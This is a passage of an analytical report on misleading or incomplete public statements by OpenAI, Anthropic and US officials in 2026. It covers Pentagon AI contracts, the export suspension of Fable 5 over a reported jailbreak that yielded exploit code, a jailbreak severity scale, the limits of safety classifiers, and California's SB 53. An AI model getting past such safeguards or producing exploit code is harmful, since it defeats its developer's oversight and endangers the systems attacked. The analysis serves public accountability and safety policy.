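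The published text also doesn't support OpenAI's claim about today's laws. Its only date, January 25, 2023, is that of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so if Hegseth relaxed the policy, the clause would apparently become less strict too. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the laws' names and do not fix a version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but not to its own weapons policies. The lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. OpenAI could still be right if an unpublished clause supports its claim, but in that case the company did not publish all the relevant language.

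### The March 2 amendment

After two days of criticism, Altman announced that OpenAI and the Pentagon were adding to the contract. One new clause bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the earlier text covered only "private information", which would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers available. Sources told Axios on March 3 that the parties had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it.

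OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a further agreement. OpenAI published no clause to that effect, and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained one. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Mulligan promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms, but then told a questioner that she was not obliged to share contract language.

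Altman wrote in a note to employees, which he also posted publicly, that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The admission was unusually direct, but it concerned timing and appearance more than accuracy. OpenAI put the new clauses at the top of its original post and said it had added them to make its principles "as clear as possible". It left the "cannot happen" answers below unchanged. If the original contract did leave open the use of purchased data, OpenAI should have told readers in the update that its first assurance had been too strong, and it did not.

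In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock calls the amendment a significant improvement on surveillance but notes that it doesn't address autonomous weapons or claim to. Carson thought it would restrict the use of commercial data more than current law does if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

### What a lawyer can mean by "surveillance"

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi's account of the dispute, also reproduces Carson's explanation of how a hostile lawyer might get around the new clauses. Suppose an analyst loads purchased location and travel records into an OpenAI model and asks who went to a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York. Most people would call that surveillance, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the clause names, defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications, and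 the analyst has intercepted nothing. The lawyer could add that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching someone over time, whereas the analyst asked a single question. On that reading, the lawyer would consider the statement "our models are not used for domestic surveillance" true, though nearly everyone else would consider it false. Asked whether the Pentagon would read the clause this way, Carson answered, "Maybe."

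Even critics of the government disagree about how officials use the word "surveillance". Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, writes that officials use it for collecting data but not for searching it afterwards. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials do almost the reverse, reserving "mass domestic surveillance" for searching whole databases and calling the building of them "gathering". Either usage excludes something that an ordinary reader would call surveillance.

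The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create another loophole. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if 1% of them were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" surveillance of them. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, used a similar qualifier under oath in 2013. When a senator asked him whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, he answered no, and then "not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the NSA routinely did.

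OpenAI's spokesperson, Kate Waters, also used qualifiers. *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026) quotes her as saying that the system cannot be used to analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, replied that such modifiers fall short of a complete prohibition. OpenAI could have avoided most of this by saying whether its models would answer the question about the mosque.

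### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI always relied on safeguards beyond the contract's wording, arguing that the Pentagon could misread or ignore any clause but that a model's refusal would stop misuse before it happened. The company wrote that under the deal it runs the safety stack itself and has "full discretion" over it. Classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests, can block uses that cross the red lines, and OpenAI can update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay "in the loop". Mulligan said usage policies on their own "are not a guarantee of anything". Altman told employees on February 27 that the government would not force a model to comply if it refused a task.

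This argument is strong. Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law, criticizes the deal in *Military AI Policy by Contract* but writes that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available. A contractor that objects to how the government uses its product usually has to seek a remedy months or years later. If OpenAI is allowed to block lawful uses that cross its red lines, its assurances could be largely right even though the published clauses are weak.

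OpenAI has not shown that it has the right to block lawful uses with its safety stack. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked something that "all lawful purposes" permits. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which sounds more like bargaining power than a contractual right. The clauses OpenAI published do not include the one on the safety stack, which matters most to its case.

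The safeguards also have technical limits. An unnamed source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations told Field that a classifier cannot detect whether a human reviewed a decision to strike, or whether a request to summarize one American's posts is part of a mass surveillance program. OpenAI's staff might notice thousands of similar requests, but the company has not said how much they can see.

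OpenAI said its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's", but it had probably not read the earlier contracts. Thezvi reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms. OpenAI's post introduces the claim with "We think" but says only much further down that it rests on "what we know", and most readers would have assumed that OpenAI had seen both contracts. Mulligan said Anthropic's classified models had reduced or removed safeguards. Thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reports that those models already had refusals, classifiers and engineers on site. OpenAI's contract may still be stronger, because nobody outside knows whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed those safeguards or the Pentagon only tolerated them.

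### Anthropic's account of the talks

Anthropic's statements were more accurate about the law, but they also omitted relevant facts. In the February 26 statement, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed safeguards on the two disputed uses. The first condition matches Hegseth's January memo, but in describing the second, Amodei did not mention that the Pentagon had just sent Anthropic new contract language. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this language was "framed as compromise" but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, later disclosed a sentence promising human oversight and the ability to override the system "as appropriate". Anthropic may well have been right that those two words made the promise meaningless,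 but a legislator who read only Amodei's statement would not have known about the offer.

The same statement said that the two uses "have never been included" in Anthropic's Pentagon contracts. Many readers would take this to mean that the contracts prohibited them, but it would also be true if the contracts never mentioned them. thezvi reports that the 2025 contract explicitly prohibited them, but nobody can confirm this without seeing its text.

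Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published on February 27, said that the company had "not yet received direct communication" from the Pentagon or the White House "on the status of our negotiations". According to the timeline in thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, which is based partly on Michael's own posts, Michael tried to reach Amodei at 5:01 p.m. and again a minute later, with an offer to keep talking. Amodei answered that he was with his executives and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14, and Anthropic published its statement at 8:25. Anthropic's claim is defensible if it means that no official had contacted the company after Hegseth's post. But a reader could easily conclude that nobody at the Pentagon had called at all, and the call bears on which side ended the talks.

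Anthropic also narrowed one claim without saying so. On Thursday it called the supply-chain label "never before applied to an American company". On Friday it changed the phrase to "never before publicly applied", which is safer because an outsider cannot rule out a secret designation.

Anthropic qualified its claim that the two exceptions had not affected "a single government mission" with the words "to the best of our knowledge". Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Pentagon officials also circulated a story that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Thezvi's sources contradict each other about whether the call behind that story took place. Thezvi found no official who said Claude had refused a request it should have accepted. Anthropic's claim therefore stands for now, although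 the Pentagon has far better records of its own missions than Anthropic does.

### The Pentagon's account

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)", according to DW. Two days later Michael added that the department did not spy on Americans' domestic communications, "including via commercial collection", and that doing so would be unlawful. These statements are hard to reconcile with what the department told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021, which was that lawyers for the Defense Intelligence Agency had approved buying Americans' location data without a warrant. Michael's statement may be literally true if "communications" excludes location records.

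After the OpenAI amendment, a Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the fight "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". This contradicted Ross Andersen's earlier report in *The Atlantic* that on the final afternoon the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data on Americans, and Anthropic refused. Hegseth also insisted that the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use "has never wavered", but within days the Pentagon had accepted a restriction from OpenAI on commercially acquired data that no statute appears to require.

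### Amodei's memo and apology

On February 27, within hours of the designation and the OpenAI deal, Amodei wrote a long memo to Anthropic's staff, which the news site The Information published on March 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes his estimate that safeguards of the kind OpenAI described were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. Amodei argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is in the loop or whether its data concerns Americans. He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*.

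Neither company has published evidence that Altman knew his statements were false. OpenAI had negotiated the deal in about two days, so its executives may have misunderstood their own contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that either deception or misunderstanding was possible. OpenAI also published the clauses in which critics found the gaps, which would be odd if it meant to hide them. The public evidence supports calling OpenAI's statements overstated and Mulligan's reply false, but it does not establish that either was a lie. The 80% figure was a guess, and if thezvi is right about Anthropic's own safeguards, it also applied to much of what Anthropic had been running.

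The memo was more informative than Anthropic's public statements in one respect. Amodei told staff that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic's February 27 statement said only that talks had reached an impasse over "two exceptions". Anyone deciding whether Congress should restrict data purchases would have wanted to know that such purchases were the remaining issue. Anthropic may have withheld this detail to protect confidential negotiations.

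Amodei also wrote in the memo that "the real reasons" for the administration's hostility included Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or praise him, while the public statements mentioned only the contract. Both explanations could be true, and a company hoping to reopen talks has an obvious motive not to accuse the president of favoritism.

On March 5, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date. He did not say which of its claims he no longer believed, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic still accused Altman of lying or still thought politics was the real cause. The White House was also an audience for the apology. Semafor reported that it had been working on a way to calm the dispute until the memo leaked.

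In the same statement, Amodei described "productive conversations" with the Pentagon over the previous several days. Michael replied that there was "no active" negotiation. *The Financial Times* had reported that the two men were in direct talks, which supports Amodei's account of those days. Michael's present-tense denial could still have been accurate on the day he made it.

### Later contracts

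On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from eight companies on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use", and Google's agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. This wording supports Amodei's February claim that the Pentagon would insist on lawful-use terms, but it does not show that the companies had to remove their safeguards. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but the announced wording does not show whether the others received the March clauses or whether OpenAI's own May agreement kept them.

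To get around the contract's secrecy, independent analysts and some OpenAI employees had proposed in March that independent lawyers read it in full and share their analysis with concerned staff. The lawyers could check whether OpenAI may block a lawful use, whether any clause ties the contract to the law as it stood in February, and whether the exclusion of intelligence agencies is binding. A similar review of Anthropic's 2025 contract could establish whether it prohibited the two disputed uses or merely left them out.

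## Statements about risk during a government order: the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic's next conflict with the government after the Pentagon dispute came in June 2026 and centered on a research report about Fable 5. Almost no outsider could read the report, just as outsiders could not read the contracts at issue in the Pentagon dispute.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to any country or to give any foreign national access to either model. US export rules count giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign users living in the country and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.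 Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute that evening, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. When Amodei told him by phone that evening that the order meant "we can't have the model out", Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

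The order probably relied on a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular buyers in China, but never on this scale. The department published neither the letter nor its reasons, so on the first evening the public knew about the order only from Anthropic's description.

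### The June 12 and June 30 statements

In its statement that evening, Anthropic described the technique that prompted the order as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same minor, previously known vulnerabilities without a bypass, and that no jailbreak disclosed to it had led to a harmful result.

The statement did not mention that Fable 5 had produced exploit code in one case. Anthropic disclosed this on June 30. By then the company had given the same task to at least eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them had produced the same demonstration.

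Anthropic treats finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it as different risks. In a July post on Fable 5's safeguards, it classed finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, and put "exploit development" in a high-risk group that it expects Fable 5 to block. By these categories, the June 12 statement mentioned the low-risk output and left out the high-risk one. The categories are also hard to reconcile with the June 30 post, which called everything the technique had unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

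Anthropic has a reasonable defense. It said on June 12 that the "level of capability" in the report was widely available from other models, and its later tests support that claim for the exploit code as well. A customer who wanted to know whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous would probably have reached the same answer whether or not Anthropic had mentioned the exploit code. But a legislator judging whether officials had overreacted would have taken Anthropic's description to mean that they had panicked over a list of old bugs. Knowing about the exploit code would have given her a reason to ask more questions, even if the answers ended up favoring Anthropic. For her, the description was a half-truth, though Anthropic's conclusion has held up so far.

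The June 12 statement also omitted the UK AI Security Institute's progress toward a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had disclosed when it launched Fable 5, as InfoQ (2026) reported. Anthropic named the institute among its testers and said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. It did refer readers to the launch post and warn that someone would probably find one eventually, but that warning was weaker than saying that a government team had already made progress toward one.

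### What Anthropic knew that evening

Willison's June 12 copy of Anthropic's statement contains the sentence "We have reviewed the report". Anthropic later changed this to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". The new wording is more accurate, because the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence and Anthropic was guessing which report the government had in mind. But Anthropic did not mark the change, so readers of the first version would not know that the company had become less certain.

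Either version shows that Anthropic already had a report. The company's June 30 post describes the exploit code as part of Amazon's findings, so if the two reports are the same, people at Anthropic could have read about the code before the company issued its statement.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had given the report, described its contents a little differently. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) quotes her on June 13 as saying that the model's output included test scripts that "could be turned into proof of concept code", which demonstrates an attack. By her account, people still had to turn the scripts into that code. She and Anthropic may have been describing the same script, since testing a security fix often involves attempting the attack. Or Anthropic may have found the exploit code only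 during the two weeks it spent reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government.

So Anthropic probably had the relevant material on June 12, but no public evidence shows that whoever wrote the statement understood the material to include exploit code. The writer's position resembles that of Larkfield's chief executive, who knew a log existed and published without asking what was in it.

Anthropic also promised to "share more details over the next 24 hours", but it does not appear to have done so. The page with the statement still had no further details in October, and the company's next full account was its June 30 post, 18 days after the statement. Reporters learned more that weekend, but from Moussouris and from unnamed people at or near the company. Negotiations may explain the delay, as Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Anthropic could have added a line to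 the original page saying that the details would have to wait, so that customers would know not to keep checking. When the exploit code appeared in the June 30 post, Anthropic did not mention that its first statement had omitted it.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the model?

On June 13 David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes the opening of his post, where he attributes the account to conversations with people inside and outside government and calls it "what I believe to be true".

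Sources on both sides support the claim that Anthropic would not withdraw the model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of unsuccessful talks on Friday to get the company to pull it. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Fable 5 was still running that evening.

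The claim that Anthropic refused a fix is weaker. The company could hardly have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, especially against a threat officials had not described. Sacks did not mention the deadline or the lack of detail. He also did not mention that, according to a source close to Anthropic who spoke to Axios, the company had notified the government several times of the June 9 launch and heard no objection. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". If that is right, a temporary pause would have been enough, and Anthropic chose not to offer one.

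Anthropic's own omission is more serious than the missing exploit code. Its June 12 statement begins with the letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and never mentions that officials had asked the company to withdraw the models that afternoon. The "timeline of events" in its June 30 post also omits the request. The first statement does refer to "verbal evidence" from the government, which suggests a conversation, but most readers would conclude that the order came without warning. A legislator deciding whether officials had acted rashly would want to know that they had asked first. Anthropic's leaders could not have overlooked the request, as they might have overlooked a detail in a technical report.

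The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also accused the company of releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse planned in a June 2 executive order on AI. However, the order's testing scheme was voluntary, and Zvi points out that it was not due to exist until July 31.

Anthropic eventually produced a fix, a new filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for people who defend computer systems. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argued that this had happened, because the new filter sends more defensive work to a weaker model. Sacks was right that Anthropic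 could block the technique, though doing so had drawbacks, as Moussouris had predicted.

### Amazon's part

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic what they had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the findings on June 11 during a call with the White House about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies.

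Other reports differ, and Zvi collects several of them. The *Financial Times* reported that Jassy raised broad concerns not specific to Anthropic, while WIRED reported that he called Bessent specifically about Fable 5. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Zvi's own unnamed source said that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

Amazon said publicly that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" on security risks and that it does not share the details. This suggests that officials approached Amazon, but according to most of the reporting, Amazon approached them. The comment is general enough to be true in either case. Amazon never said publicly whether its researchers considered Fable 5 riskier than competing models, which mattered a great deal because the order applied to only one company.

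### The outside reviewer and the severity of the bypass

Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that the order was "misguided". She mentioned scripts for testing fixes in that post, but not that they could be turned into attack code, a possibility she had described to the *Washington Examiner*.

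More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued other models could reproduce the findings. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, and believed she was the only outside expert who had. Their views on what AI models can generally do were useful, but the public was relying on one reader, whom Anthropic had picked, for an account of what the report contained. Neither Amazon nor the government is known to have shown it to an outside expert of its own choosing.

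The letter also leaves a technical objection unanswered. The researchers tested Fable 5 on published flaws and on flaws they had planted. If weaker models can find those too, the test shows that Fable 5 gave no special help in those cases, but it is little evidence of whether the same technique would work on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Zvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, suggests trying the technique on unpatched software with a weakness that Mythos found and other models missed. Anthropic's June 30 post compares models only on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Its claim that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" is therefore well supported for the researchers' tests, but less well supported for other flaws an attacker might target.

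Government testing may have covered this gap. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards with and without the new filter. If the center published its results, outsiders could see whether it had tried harder targets.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak "minor". In July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four counts:

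- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could discover the technique

The scorer adds up the ratings to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the first rating is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

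The bypass would rate CJS-0 if judged only by the cases in Amazon's report, because every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, and it would keep that rating however easy the technique was to discover. An official worried about harder targets would dispute the CJS-0 rating, and the result would depend on which tests the scorer ran. The scale would at least have made Anthropic's June 12 statement easier to check, because the company would have had to justify "minor" by saying what the model produced and which other models it had compared.

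### The earlier dispute over Mythos

Officials were unhappy with Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. The company had been giving selected organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers found the flaws. It showed the administration a list of 111 more organizations, and officials approved it. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarizes a Washington Post report that officials then learned of about 50 others that already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan add that, according to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

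The *Post* relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo notes that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. Other news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. But a source close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to cut off a telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so.

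Neither Anthropic's June 12 statement nor Sacks's account mentioned any of this. Sacks wrote that it was wrong to tie the order to the administration's earlier clashes with Anthropic. He may have meant only the Pentagon dispute, but if the NSA was already asking for controls, his account misled readers about the order's origin. Anthropic's response to reports about China was also narrow. Its spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not brought up Chinese access to Mythos when the two sides discussed the Fable 5 jailbreak. That can be true of Friday's calls even though officials had raised a closely related concern weeks before, and readers unaware of the earlier request would probably have thought the subject was new.

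### Was it a "misunderstanding"?

Anthropic ended its June 12 statement by saying, "We believe this is a misunderstanding." Moussouris's opinion that officials had misread the paper supports that view. So does the mismatch between a report about known and planted flaws and an order that shut down two models worldwide.

The word is too mild, though, to describe the whole conflict. The two sides had talked for hours, and officials had rejected Anthropic's argument that the technique was simple and available elsewhere. They disagreed with the company about how much risk to accept from a model this capable and about who should decide. Lutnick's "That's the point" also suggests that he understood what the order would do.

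Under *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts that undercut its apparent basis. Anthropic's opinion about the report was probably sincere, but the company knew that it had declined a request to withdraw the models and that officials had already objected to one of its Mythos customers. A more accurate statement would have been "We believe the government has misjudged this report, and we declined its request to withdraw the models." That would have been harder to say to officials whom Anthropic needed to win over, and to investors, since the company had already filed to go public. By June 30, Anthropic was calling the outcome a "constructive resolution" and no longer described the episode as a misunderstanding.

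### What outsiders could have known, and when

| Date | Publicly available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | The order's effect; Anthropic's view that the findings were minor | The letter, the afternoon request, Amazon's role, the exploit code |
| June 13 | Amazon's role; Sacks's claim of a refusal; the 90-minute deadline; Moussouris's remark about proof-of-concept code | Amazon's report; the details of the Mythos dispute |
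| June 18 | The license terms; the Mythos dispute and the NSA's reported view | Whether either had influenced the order |
| June 30 | The exploit code; Anthropic's comparison with other models; the new filter | The government's own test results |
| Mid-July | Testimony that the order rested on a government risk assessment | The assessment |

On June 12, customers mostly needed to know how long the models would be gone, but Anthropic said only that it was working to restore them "as soon as possible". About a week later, Chris Cauri, one of its managing directors, told reporters in Seoul that the company was "very confident" the models would return "in the coming days". Talks in Washington had stalled shortly before he spoke, though Politico then reported that the two sides were working on a deal. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, but Fable 5 did not return until July 1.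 A business that delayed finding another supplier because of Cauri's forecast would have waited almost two weeks for Fable 5.

Customers who followed the technical news could have worked out much about the risk before June 30. Moussouris's remark about proof-of-concept code was public on June 13, and two days later Fortune (2026) explained that attackers could use the same process to find flaws. But customers would have had to find these points in the press and recognize that they qualified Anthropic's statement.

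Legislators had less information to work with because they were asking about the government's reasons. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop in mid-June that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether national security or "something else" was behind the order. Neither side had published anything that would have let him answer those questions. He called for a law with clear rules for testing and approving frontier models, which he could defend whichever explanation was right.

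In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He acknowledged that no other agency had conducted a review and said the rules did not require one. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, according to Anthropic, considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. These accounts are compatible if the center assessed how much damage the model could do without its safeguards and tested the safeguards separately. Without the assessment, the committee could not tell whether it had done so.

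## Laws against misleading statements about AI safety

Rule 10b-5 protects only people who traded securities. A customer or legislator misled by one of the statements about the Pentagon contracts or Fable 5 would have to rely on a different law. Several such laws now apply to frontier developers, but each covers only certain subjects or audiences.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its operative text, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, forbids frontier developers to make statements that are "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its own safety framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53*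 (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. OpenAI's assurance that mass surveillance under its Pentagon contract "cannot happen" therefore almost certainly fell outside the ban, however inaccurate it was.

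SB 53 covers only part of Anthropic's June 12 statement on Fable 5. The claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak concerned how the company manages catastrophic risk, but the omission of the officials' request that afternoon did not. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that the public can already get "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's argument that other AI models could find the same flaws does not fit this exclusion, because those are foundation models too. The argument would still help the company claim that the findings were immaterial.

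The ban does not require proof of intent, but it exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Larkfield's chief executive, who posted that the safeguards "held" without asking for the filter's log, could answer a Rule 10b-5 claim by arguing that the post was hasty but not reckless. Under SB 53, assuming the attack code was dangerous enough to count, an honest belief would not be enough if a careful executive would have checked the log first. California also would not have to find an investor who lost money. The text does not specify whether the company must prove good faith or the state must disprove it.

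The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception to address opponents' concerns. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. According to a California Legislature analysis, the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but apparently pay no fine under it.

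A participant in the forum discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but less for system cards, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

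Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Most qualifying incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophe, but an incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

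The break-in at Hugging Face triggered none of these rules, according to a Politico report summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training or evaluation. Even when an incident qualifies, the public cannot compare the company's report with its press statements, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish only anonymized totals.

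### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first model the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) called the case a possible first test of the law.

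The dispute is over the row for models with High cybersecurity ability in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The safeguards column requires OpenAI to have protections against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, in place for "large-scale internal deployment". It adds no further condition. According to the column on dangers beside it, a model able to bypass OpenAI's containment and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

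The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, which meant that a High rating alone was enough to require the protections. OpenAI read the two columns together and held that a model needed the protections only if it also had long-range autonomy. In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest the stricter reading. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

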